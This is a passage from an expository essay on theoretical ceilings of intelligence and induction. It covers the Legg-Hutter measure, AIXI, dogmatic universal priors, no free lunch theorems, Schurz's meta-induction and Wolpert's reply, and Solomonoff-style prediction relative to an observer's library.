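The measure orders some simple agents as one would expect. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses every regularity. A basic learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, but it fails in a game that rewards only a change of move, because it doesn't remember its last move. A learner with a longer memory succeeds there. To do well on a playground slide, where climbing up brings no reward and sliding down brings a large one, it must also plan one step ahead.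 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below even the basic learner because it can only play chess, which is just one environment, with a fairly long program.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with the weights as probabilities. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, works through all possible continuations and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

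A toy version has only two environments, each with two buttons and ten rounds. In the first, the left button gives a reward of 0.1 every time and the right button gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Suppose the shortest programs for the first and second environments are one bit and two bits long, so that their weights are 1/2 and 1/4.

| Policy | Left button pays (weight 1/2) | Right button pays (weight 1/4) | Score |
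|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Try right first, then keep whichever pays | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.700 |
| Try left first, then keep whichever pays | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.725 |

AIXI would follow the last policy. It assigns the first environment twice the probability of the second, so it tries the left button, and the result of that single press identifies which environment it is in.

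For the general proof, suppose someone draws an environment at random, with the weights as probabilities, and an agent acts in it without being told which one it is. The agent's expected reward is then the weighted sum that defines its score. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest expected reward under this random draw, so no agent can score higher. This result is not very surprising, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the equations for AIXI. The ceiling is always below 1, since one of the computable environments gives no reward whatever the agent does.

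*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence, and says the main difficulty is that no program can compute either AIXI or the measure. But computable agents can get arbitrarily close to the ceiling. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved this for a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for very little. An agent only has to follow a table of what AIXI would do in the first k rounds, and can then do anything. With four possible percepts per round and k = 50, the table would need more than 10^29 entries. Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether a future no free lunch theorem might limit how intelligent a computable agent could be. The table shows that no such limit exists below the ceiling in this version of the measure, although nobody could build the table.

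### The reply to Edmonds and the free lunch for learners

Legg and Hutter answered Edmonds's argument against universal intelligence by pointing out that the no free lunch theorems don't apply to their average, because it doesn't weight environments uniformly. Rathmanner and Hutter add that general learning requires assuming only that the environment has some structure, without specifying which kind.

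This reply is correct but incomplete, because some unequal weights also produce a tie. Igel and Toussaint showed that all optimizers perform equally well whenever shuffled versions of the same function have the same weight. A defender of this reply must also show that simplicity weights break this symmetry, and how much difference that makes.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, answered the first part for learners. Their learner has seen the labels, each 0 or 1, of all but k of the 2^n strings of n bits. If every label so far is 1, it predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it always predicts 0 or always predicts 1, whichever has an average error of at most 1/2 in those cases. The all-1s labeling has a short program however large n is, so its weight never falls below some fixed amount. Only 2^k − 1 other labelings give 1 to every string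 the learner has seen, and their programs must specify where the 0s are, so their weights shrink toward zero as n grows. For large enough n, the learner's average error is therefore below 1/2.

The advantage may be minute, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". They prove more about a learner that always chooses the simplest labeling consistent with its data. If it has seen a small share of the labels, its error on the rest is at most about

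2 × (complexity of the true labeling) / (number of labels seen)

If the rule takes 500 bits to describe and there are 100,000 labels, the error is at most about 1%, ignoring constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at a few hundred bits each. This bound holds for any rule with a short description, whereas the first result is an average over rules.

Lattimore and Hutter's learner requires a varied set of examples. Suppose the points are the 16 strings from 0000 to 1111 and the label is the first bit. A learner that is given only the first eight strings, all labeled 0, predicts 0 for the other eight and is wrong every time. If coin tosses decide which labels it is given, it will probably find the rule. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that any learner does well without good examples, even under simplicity weights. Their learner is also uncomputable, though they suggest that ordinary compression programs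 could approximate it.

### The free lunch for optimizers is limited

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, study optimizers under the same kind of weights. They consider functions that are 1 at a single point, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. All such functions are shuffled versions of one another. But with a million points, "the needle is at the first point" takes only a few bits to specify, while a typical position takes about 20. The two functions therefore have different weights, so some optimizers do better than others on some performance measure. Everitt and colleagues prove that, with enough points, optimizers also differ in the average number of tests they need to find the highest value.

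They then show that even the best optimizer can gain only a limited amount. For any computable optimizer, a short program can simulate it on every function and output one whose highest value the optimizer finds last. This program is only slightly longer than the optimizer's own, however many points there are, so the function it outputs has at least some fixed weight c. The average number of tests is therefore at least c times the number of points. This resembles Putnam's argument about learning machines, except that here the bad case has a guaranteed weight in the average.

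Needle functions also limit the average performance of an uncomputable optimizer, to which that argument may not apply. A needle function's complexity is at most a constant plus the number of bits needed to specify the needle's position. There is one such function for each position, so together they keep a fixed share of the weight as the number of points grows. Suppose 1% of the weight is on needle functions, with every position equally likely. With a million points, any search needs about 500,000 tests on average to find the needle, so its average over all functions is at least 5,000 tests.

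These limits may matter little in practice. For an optimizer with a 100-bit program, Everitt and colleagues estimate c at around 2^(−100), which for a million points guarantees far less than one test. The limits also don't constrain scores that can't grow with the number of points, such as the chance of success within 1,000 tests. They do show that functions favored by simplicity weights can be hard to search, because a function with a short description may give no clue about where its highest value is.

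### Changing the machine costs a predictor little

The weights depend on the choice of universal machine. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. If an ordinary universal machine is fed random input, it prints a given string s of a million coin tosses with probability around 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if the first bit of its input is 0, and if the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as the first machine would. This machine is also universal, but it prints s with probability more than 1/2.

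This hardly harms a learner that predicts a sequence bit by bit. Suppose the learner uses Solomonoff induction and predicts whichever bit has more weight. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, as in the majority vote over cryptographic keys. A true program of K bits always keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so the learner makes at most K mistakes. With Müller's second machine, the learner may at first predict the string s, but the first bit that differs from s rules it out. All the other programs are only one bit longer than before, which allows at most one more mistake.

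In general, switching to a machine that needs a 1,000-bit translator program allows at most 1,000 more mistakes, however long the sequence is.

A similar calculation for agents gives a much weaker guarantee. If the translator has c bits, the weight of each environment falls by a factor of at most 2^c, and so does any given agent's score. Scores only range from 0 to 1, and a 7-bit translator gives a factor of 128, so a score of 0.9 could fall to 0.007. For a predictor, a bad machine adds a fixed number of mistakes, which matters less as the sequence gets longer. The factor in an agent's score doesn't become less important in this way, because there is no growing quantity to offset it.

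Agents also find it harder than predictors to correct wrong assumptions, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but generally not the rewards of actions it avoids. A mistaken belief about an untried action can therefore last forever.

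### The dogmatic prior

A universal prior is any weighting that gives every computable environment some weight, and each such prior defines its own version of AIXI. Leike and Hutter show that, for any computable policy π, AIXI follows π under some universal prior. They call such a prior dogmatic.

The construction starts from an ordinary universal prior and adds an environment, called here the punishing world. As long as the agent follows π, the punishing world behaves exactly like the lottery over all computable environments. Once the agent departs from π, the reward is zero forever. The new prior gives the punishing world a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the old weights by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new prior is universal too.

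The proof compares following π with departing from it:

1. The punishing world starts out 1/ε times as likely as the ordinary lottery. The probabilities are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, that is about 99% and 1%.
2. While the agent follows π, both produce every observation and reward with the same probability. No experience can favor one over the other, so the two probabilities never change.
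3. If the agent keeps following π, it expects the same reward in both. Call this V.
4. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing in the punishing world and at most 1 in the ordinary lottery. Its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
5. Whenever V is greater than ε, following π is therefore the only best action.

Suppose π is "always press the left button", and each round the left button gives a reward of 0.1 and the right button gives 1. With ε = 0.01, AIXI would keep pressing left and never learn that the right button gives more. Its reasoning is correct, because pressing right has a lower expected reward under its initial prior. It would abandon π only if the expected reward from following it fell to about 0.01 or below.

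Leike and Hutter also apply this to a task in which an agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only every third bit correctly, which is worse than the half it would get by tossing a coin. The problem disappears if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then has no effect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the general conclusion that a bad universal prior can prevent AIXI from ever converging to the best actions.

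### What other universal priors do to the ceiling

For any universal prior, there is a highest score, which the matching version of AIXI attains. But Leike and Hutter show that the choice of prior can greatly change which agents score near the top, what they score, and how far they are ahead of other agents.

An AIXI with one prior can score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that uses another. To build such an agent, choose a computable policy that scores very badly on that measure and give AIXI a dogmatic prior, which makes it follow that policy. "AIXI" therefore names a family of agents, and the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent holds only if the agent and the measure use the same weights.

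One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment has a weight of 0.99 and all the others share the remaining 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while the ceiling is at least 0.99. The same construction gives a low score to any agent whose first action one can predict, including a person, so the gap between human performance and the ceiling can be almost the entire scale.

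The headroom can also be almost zero. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a universal prior that puts its score as close to the ceiling as we like. This dogmatic prior lowers the ceiling to about what the policy earned under the original prior. If a program could reproduce a particular person's behavior, there would be a universal prior under which no agent could score much higher than that person. The theorem therefore rules out any proof that the headroom is large under every universal prior.

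A universal prior can even make all policies tie, as in the no free lunch theorems. Suppose the agent acts for m rounds and chooses between two actions in each. On Leike and Hutter's machine, every program must begin with a key of m bits, and the machine swaps the two actions in round t if bit t of the key is 1. All 2^m keys are equally likely, so the environment receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and none can beat random choice, even though simpler environments still have more weight.

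Agents can also be compared without weighting environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. Suppose another policy seems to improve on policy π. After some history, the two choose different actions. An environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts like π and 0 to any other. The other policy does worse than π there, so it doesn't improve on π everywhere. Even an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal. Without weights, then, this criterion puts every agent at the top of the ranking, so every agent reaches the ceiling.

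### Whether such machines are too contrived to matter

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They suggested allowing only simple machines and expected the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also found that their ordering of simple agents didn't depend much on which natural machine they used.

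Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but those machines aren't far from ordinary ones by the usual measure, the length of the program needed to translate between them. The dogmatic machine can run any program of the original machine with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Translating in the other direction takes a program that describes the policy π, ε and the original machine, and the description of π is very short for "always press left". Even if short translators were required in both directions, somebody would still have to choose the reference machine to compare others with.

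*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) suggests that the score's dependence on the choice of machine might even be useful. On a machine where games related to chess have the shortest programs, the score would measure chess intelligence. That is a reasonable use of the formula, but it means that each machine defines its own kind of intelligence, with its own ceiling.

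### The search for a natural machine

The dependence would be harmless if there were a mathematical reason to treat one machine as the natural choice. Müller tried to find one by measuring how hard it is for machines to imitate one another. His second machine can imitate the first after reading a single 1, but the first can imitate the second only if its input includes the whole million-bit string s. Unnatural machines might generally be hard to imitate.

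Müller considers a random walk among universal machines. Once a machine has read a 0 or a 1, it treats the rest of its input differently, so it has in effect become another machine. At least one of the two bits leads to a machine that is still universal. If both do, the walk picks one at random. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights for the machines.

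Müller proved that no such pattern exists. One can build an infinite chain of universal machines, each of which becomes the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters this chain may never return. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine imitates many slightly modified copies of itself.

Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines could exclude the chain, and for some sets the shares do exist. But there is no basis for choosing one such set over another. If a set works, so does the set made by renaming every machine's output strings according to a fixed rule, such as one that swaps a string of a million 0s with the random string s. Müller argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence will fail too, because of this freedom to rename things.

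His argument concerns what mathematics can determine by itself. People could still choose a machine for other reasons, such as how easy it is to build or how well it reflects what an observer already knows, but the ceiling would then depend on those reasons.

### Adding exploration

An agent that explores enough can overcome a bad prior. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013 by adding phases of exploration to an agent like AIXI. In every computable environment and for every universal prior, BayesExp's average shortfall compared with the best policy approaches zero over time, which is not guaranteed for AIXI.

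However, the guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. An agent that has entered a trap with no rewards has no shortfall, because no policy could do better there. BayesExp also has to try actions that it predicts will be extremely damaging or dangerous. In the game with the twenty $10 notes, exploring thoroughly would include giving the answer that gets the player shot.

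The prior also loses its influence if the agent considers only a standard class of environments in which no mistake is permanent, and plans further and further ahead. An agent that maximizes expected reward then approaches the best possible performance whatever its prior, much as agent D in the example with board games and ball games identified the game and then played as well as the specialist. If one scored agents only by their long-run rewards in these environments, the same agent would reach the ceiling under any weights.

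The Legg-Hutter measure is different, because it includes environments with traps and counts the rewards an agent misses while learning. Exploration changes an agent's behavior but not the weights in the measure. An agent that explores would score close to zero on a measure dominated by the punishing world.

### Treating rewards and punishments alike

Alexander and Hutter propose a condition that rules out some machines. They allow negative rewards and pair each environment with a mirror image in which every reward has the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. Given a suitable encoding of environments, one can make any universal machine symmetric by requiring every program to begin with a keyword that determines whether the rewards are reversed.

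On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores 0. It acts the same way in an environment and in its mirror image, so it loses in one whatever it gains by luck in the other. An agent that does nothing can therefore no longer score near the top of a scale with a high ceiling. An agent that pursues punishments as skillfully as another pursues rewards gets the negative of the other's score.

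But symmetry doesn't prevent rigging against agents that do respond to rewards. Suppose nearly all the weight is on one environment and its mirror image. The environment opens with a tiny reward, then gives a large punishment for the action that a certain agent, the target, would take next, and a large reward for any other. The mirror image opens with a tiny punishment, then rewards that same action and punishes the others. If the target takes the same action in both, its rewards and punishments cancel out. If it takes a different action after the opening punishment, it is punished in both. Either way it scores about 0 or less, while an agent that avoids the target's action after the opening reward and takes it after the opening punishment scores close to the maximum.

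Alexander and Hutter show that a machine can also be symmetric under all relabelings of the actions, so that "always press left" and "always press right" get the same score. Each such condition removes some arbitrary preferences, but requiring too many would bring back the tie. Leike and Hutter's machine with the m-bit keys is symmetric even under relabelings that change from round to round, so no policy on it can do better than any other. A useful measure has to keep some asymmetry, and none of these conditions determines which.

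### Simple environments almost determine the score

The measure includes infinitely many environments but gives nearly all its weight to a few of them. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in the others almost completely determines its score. A hundred bits are enough to store about a dozen characters of text. (The exact threshold depends on the machine, and the machine with m-bit keys has no programs that short if m is 1,000.)

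An environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits has a weight of less than 10^(−300). If two agents perform equally well in everything except one such environment, their scores are practically equal, even if that environment is the only one people care about. Skill at finding simple patterns presumably also helps in complicated worlds, and Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score must do reasonably well in many of them. But two agents with scores near the ceiling could still differ greatly in what they can do on Earth. In the self-driving car example from *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an agent that starts with detailed knowledge of our surroundings would drive much better than AIXI, which would have to learn everything about roads from experience.

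The choice of machine also matters most for short programs, and environments with programs of at most 100 bits supply almost the entire score.

Alexander instead proposes deciding which of two agents is more intelligent by a vote among environments. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. With infinitely many environments, there are consistent ways to decide such an election without making any single environment a dictator, whose vote always settles the result. These methods require a free ultrafilter, which specifies the sets of environments that count as a winning majority. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down, and different ones can rank the same two agents differently.

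Practical tests need a computable measure. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and using a version of complexity that also counts running time. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much energy intelligence requires, starts from their measure but replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, and whoever draws up the list chooses the difficulty weight of each task.

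## The view that a ceiling can be set by comparison with available rivals

Every score discussed so far depends on how one weights the environments. A different approach is to require only that a method do nearly as well as each rival one could have used instead, whatever the environment. The best available rival then sets the ceiling.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed an early version of this view in reply to Hume. Nobody can show in advance that extrapolating from the past will succeed, but Reichenbach argued that it will succeed if any method can. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) explains that this argument failed because logic alone can't rule out a clairvoyant who predicts better than someone who extrapolates. Schurz's own version treats the clairvoyant as another rival to learn from.

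### Regret and the mixture bound

Regret is how much worse a method does than a named rival on the same data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines it for forecasters who watch a sequence of 0s and 1s and give a probability for each next bit. A forecaster who gave probability p to the bit that occurred has a log loss of log₂(1/p), so one who always says 50% has a loss of 1 on every bit. Over a whole sequence x, the losses add up to log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to x, found by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each bit that occurred.

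A mixture starts with a weight for each rival and predicts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each bit, it multiplies every rival's weight by the probability that the rival gave to that bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The probability it gives to the whole sequence is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + ...

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the starting weights. No term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for each rival i. Therefore

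regret = log₂(1/ξ(x)) − log₂(1/νᵢ(x)) = log₂(νᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ)

With 1,000 equally weighted rivals, the regret is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the best of them loses 200,000 bits on a sequence of a million, the mixture loses at most 200,010. This bound holds for every sequence, even one that an opponent chooses to make the mixture predict badly, and nobody has to know beforehand which rival will be best.

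The bound is consistent with the no free lunch theorems. Suppose a mixture gives half its weight to a forecaster who always says 50% and half to one who is certain that every bit will be 1. On a sequence of a million 1s, the mixture loses about 1 bit, while the 50% forecaster loses a million. On every other sequence of that length, the mixture loses a million and one bits, only one more than the 50% forecaster. Averaged uniformly over all the sequences, the mixture therefore does slightly worse, despite its large advantage on one of them.

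### Learning from the record of other methods

Schurz distinguishes object-induction, which extrapolates from past events, from meta-induction, which extrapolates from the past success of methods. A meta-inductive forecaster considers every accessible method, meaning every method whose predictions and track record they can find out. The candidates can include scientists, blind guessers and prophets. If a clairvoyant predicted better than the scientists, the forecaster would soon follow the clairvoyant.

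The simplest version, imitate-the-best, copies whichever candidate has the best record so far. It is easy to defeat. Suppose a forecaster uses it to predict each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. The candidates are "always tasty" and "never tasty", and the forecaster says "tasty" when they are tied. If bad and good bowls alternate, starting with a bad one, the forecaster is wrong every day, although each candidate is right half the time.

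Schurz therefore recommends predicting a weighted average, with weights that grow exponentially with each candidate's success. With the alternating bowls, this forecaster says roughly 50% every day and earns about half the possible credit, as each candidate does. In general, if there are m candidates and scores lie between 0 and 1, then after n rounds

best candidate's average score − forecaster's average score ≤ 1.77 × √(ln m / n)

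For 1,000 candidates, the shortfall is at most 0.047 after 10,000 rounds and 0.005 after a million. A similar guarantee holds if new candidates keep arriving, as long as their number grows more slowly than exponentially.

A forecaster who has to answer yes or no can't give a weighted average. The forecaster can answer at random, using the weights as probabilities, but the guarantee then covers only the expected score, and it fails if the events can respond to the random choice. Schurz instead proposes a group of k forecasters who divide their answers. If the weighted average is 0.7, seven out of ten say yes. The group's average score meets the same bound with an extra shortfall of at most 1/(2k), or 0.05 for a group of ten.

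Schurz presents meta-induction as a solution to Hume's problem in two steps. First, a mathematical proof shows that learning from the track records of accessible methods is optimal, without assuming anything about the future. Second, those records show that scientific induction has been far more successful than prophecy, which justifies relying on it for now. Schurz concedes that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent candidates. If all 1,000 candidates are guessing, the theorem guarantees only that meta-induction will do nearly as well as the luckiest of them.

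### Wolpert's reply to Schurz

Wolpert replied in 2023 that meta-induction is subject to the no free lunch theorems like everything else. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) count 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules for a three-day version of the oatmeal example. Every rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. The table shows how many predictions the two candidates and imitate-the-best get right, with T for a tasty bowl and N for a bad one.

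| History | Always tasty | Never tasty | Imitate-the-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| TTN | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| NNT | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| NNN | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The totals are equal, but the worst shortfalls differ. "Always tasty" falls three behind the better candidate in the history NNN, and "never tasty" falls three behind in TTT. Imitate-the-best never falls more than two behind, but it falls behind in five histories, while each candidate does so in four. Wolpert classifies regret bounds as history-by-history comparisons of two methods. Wolpert argues that such comparisons give no reason to prefer one method under the usual theory of rational choice, because only each method's expected score matters in that theory.

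Wolpert also argues that no method is sure to succeed whenever some method does. Suppose cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each choose between two learners that always make opposite predictions. Whenever one procedure is right, the other is wrong. By the no free lunch theorem, there must be some distribution of problems on which anti-cross-validation does better than a coin toss, and on that distribution cross-validation does worse. This refutes a guarantee for cross-validation but not Schurz's theorem, because anti-cross-validation could itself be one of the candidates, and the forecaster would follow it if its record were better.

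Schurz answers that summing over all histories amounts to giving them equal probability, which already assumes that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same objection. Wolpert points to the version of the theorem that averages over all possible distributions. But Schurz is right that this version depends on uniformity too, because its average also gives every history the same overall weight.

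The two sides' theorems are compatible. Someone who has probabilities for the possible histories should choose the method with the best expected score, and a cap on regret adds nothing. Hume's problem concerns someone without justified probabilities, for whom a cap on regret is one of the few guarantees available. Wolpert's practical objection is stronger. The theorems assume a forecaster who can revise the weights after every observation, but scientists usually compare only a few theories and change them rarely.

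### Justifying a learning rule relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reach a similar position for learners that generalize from labeled examples. They argue that the no free lunch theorems treat a learner as taking only data as input. Many standard learning rules also need a model, the set of hypotheses the user wants to consider. The inductive bias is in the model, and the rule can be good or bad at using whatever model it is given.

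For example, one rule picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data, and another picks the one with the most. If the model contains 1,000 hypotheses and the training data consist of 10,000 random examples, a standard calculation gives the first rule at least a 99% chance of picking a hypothesis whose error rate on new cases from the same source is within about 5 percentage points of the lowest in the model. This guarantee holds for any model of that size, and the second rule has no such guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation against anti-cross-validation in the same way.

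This gives a ceiling relative to the model, namely the accuracy of its best hypothesis. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the ceiling will be low if no hypothesis in the model fits the data well. They reject the search for a general principle that the world is friendly to induction, and hold that people have to justify their assumptions case by case.

### No free lunch for learning how to learn

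Ebtekar and colleagues show that trying to learn from experience which model to use meets the same obstacle. In their example with the numbers 0 to 18, a learner has seen a function map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three cases, split evenly among the 19 possible values at 0, with about 15 quintillion for each. Choosing a small family of functions protects the learner from overfitting (fitting the training data well but new data badly), but it doesn't settle which small family to choose. Preferring polynomials of low degree isn't a general solution either, since it does very badly on the simple rule that sends 0 through 9 to 0 and 10 through 18 to 10.

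Suppose the learner faces a series of such problems and eventually sees the complete function in each. The theorem is that after any number of solved problems, every possible function is still the answer to the next problem in equally many of the remaining cases. This follows from applying the ordinary theorem to the list of problems, with each whole function treated as a single label. For instance, eight functions assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. If the answers to the first five problems were all constant functions, there are still eight possible answers to the sixth, one for each function.

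Evolution doesn't avoid this. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the 19 numbers to themselves. Each day, the creatures receive a number, and only those that return it survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors return those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only 1 in 19 survivors will pass a test on a new number, which is no better than chance. Selection can favor a useful bias only if the first generation already had some bias.

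Ebtekar and colleagues use this result to criticize Goldblum and colleagues, who attributed the success of neural networks to the low complexity they share with real data. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what that complexity is relative to and why anyone should expect it to stay low, though they don't dispute the findings. Arguing from the past success of simple models is itself an attempt to learn which bias to use, so the theorem applies to that argument too.

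### The information vantage point

In their own answer, Ebtekar and colleagues borrow from Schurz the idea of competing only with accessible rivals. They measure how accessible a method is by the length of the shortest instructions that would produce it, given all the information the observer already has, which they call the observer's information vantage point. Instructions for producing *Hamlet*, for example, could be the full text, a shorter compressed file, or, for someone with an internet connection, a one-line download command.

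Formally, the vantage point is a universal machine with access to a library q, which might contain a snapshot of the web. The ideal predictor M^q is Solomonoff induction with this library added, a mixture that favors short programs. Suppose a state-of-the-art predictor is billions of bits long, but a command of 40 characters, or 320 bits, can fetch it from the library. By the mixture bound, M^q loses at most about 320 bits more than this predictor, plus a constant that depends on the machine. Without the library, the bound could be billions of bits.

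The library also reduces the problem of choosing a universal machine. An observer with access to a more suitable machine can put a translator for it in the library and refer to it with a short pointer. Ebtekar and colleagues still need a reference machine to define the lengths, and suggest that people agree on one for which the constants in their theorems are small.

### What a rival must know in order to win

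Theorem 3 improves on the bound by program length. It counts only the information about the data x that a rival's code p contains and the library q lacks. This is the number of bits by which the ideal predictor's loss on x would fall if someone added p to the library:

information in p about x = loss of M^q on x − loss of M^(p,q) on x

Here M^(p,q) is the ideal predictor with both p and q in its library. The theorem states that

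regret of M^q against p ≤ information in p about x + c

where c depends only on the reference machine. The proof has three steps, each of which holds up to a constant:

1. An ideal predictor with p in its library does at least as well as the rival, because a short program can run p.
2. Adding q to that library can't make it worse, because a short program can ignore q.
3. The rival's loss is therefore at least that of M^(p,q), so the regret is at most the difference between the losses of M^q and M^(p,q).

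On an exam with 10,000 yes-or-no answers that look random to anyone without the key, a rival whose code contains the key loses nothing, while M^q loses about 10,000 bits. Theorem 3 allows this difference because the key would save M^q 10,000 bits. If the rival's code instead contains a million random bits unrelated to the exam, the bound by program length allows a regret of about a million bits, but those bits add almost nothing to the regret that Theorem 3 allows.

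A further theorem shows that nobody can reliably create such knowledge from nothing. If a program of r bits writes a rival using coin tosses, the rival's expected information about the data is at most r bits plus a constant. The probability of exceeding this limit by k bits is at most 2^(−k), or about one in a million for 20 bits. If human engineers are computable, they too can pass on only the information available from their vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that no realistic predictor can be substantially better than M^q.

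This is a ceiling on prediction for everyone who shares a library, and it could in principle be used to tell whether an error comes from a poor algorithm or insufficient data. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that identify water birds by the water behind them. If M^q avoided this mistake with the same training data, a better algorithm could too; otherwise, the classifier would need further data or assumptions.

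### An ideal that no program can compute

M^q is uncomputable, so it isn't an available method. Sterkenburg, whose critique Ebtekar and colleagues cite, considers this a fundamental failure. A universal predictor should be computable and do nearly as well as every computable predictor. Putnam's argument shows that nothing can meet both conditions. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence on which the predictor loses at least 1 bit at each step. The program itself loses nothing, so the predictor's regret grows without bound.

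The standard form of Solomonoff induction is an attempt to widen the class of permitted predictors until it contains its own best member. It admits probabilities that a program can approximate ever more closely from below, and this class of probability assignments contains universal members. But a forecast for the next bit is a ratio of two of these probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can go up and down, so nobody can tell how close they are. If these weaker forecasts are admitted, a version of Putnam's argument applies again. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every higher level of uncomputability in the standard hierarchy.

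Advocates reply that real systems can approximate the ideal. Sterkenburg objects that every approximation is computable, so Putnam's argument applies to it and it lacks the property that made the ideal attractive. Any computable method also counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine. The advice to approximate the ideal then means little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible, and any reason to prefer one approximation to another is a reason for a particular inductive bias.

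Ebtekar and colleagues present M^q as an idealization with unlimited computing time. A simple approximation runs all programs in parallel, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length. It competes well with every short and fast rival, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the length of the rival's program. For the 40-character command, the slowdown would be a factor of about 10^96.

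The ceiling may therefore be far above anything that people can build. For instance, M^q soon predicts almost every bit of a cryptographic generator's output, while efficient predictors do no better than guessing. Theorem 3 shows that accessible rivals can't do much better than M^q, but leaves open the possibility that they all do much worse.

### Decisions and actions

Theorem 3 holds only for log loss, under which an uncertain predictor can limit its losses by saying 50%. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it fails when the predictor must answer yes or no. If M^q always names the bit it rates more probable, and the sequence always contains the other one, every answer is wrong, although either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Both rivals are very short programs with practically no information about the data, so the theorem would allow almost no regret. Ebtekar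 and colleagues add that such a sequence seems unnatural, because producing it requires the predictions of M^q, which no program can compute.

A further difficulty is that actions change what happens next, so two agents who act differently will soon face different situations, whereas two forecasters can be compared on the same sequence. Schurz extends meta-induction to games in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, such as slot machines. This works if regret is measured against the payoffs on offer in each round. But this measure gives little protection against traps, because a player who has followed a bad candidate into one accumulates no further regret.

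In Legg and Hutter's game with twenty $10 notes, no player can be sure of matching both the rival who says "No" at the thirteenth note and the rival who says "Yes". Leike and Hutter's results on bad priors also concern environments of this kind. The regret bounds for prediction therefore do not set a ceiling for agents in general.

### A different ceiling for each observer

Even for prediction, a small regret doesn't mean a small loss. On coin tosses, M^q does about as badly as other predictors. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the environment. If a computable process generates the data, and describing it takes K bits with the library's help, then the expected total loss of M^q exceeds that of any predictor at all by at most K bits plus a constant. They consider this result weaker because K may be very large if the library contains little about the process.

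The same information can also lead to two different ideals. Suppose an observer has seen a long run of 0s and wants to predict what follows. If the run counts as the start of the sequence, the probability of a 1 shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. If the run goes into the library and the sequence starts afresh, the probability of a 1 under M^q stays above a fixed minimum, however long the run. The first ideal is compared with rivals on the whole sequence, and the second only on the new part.

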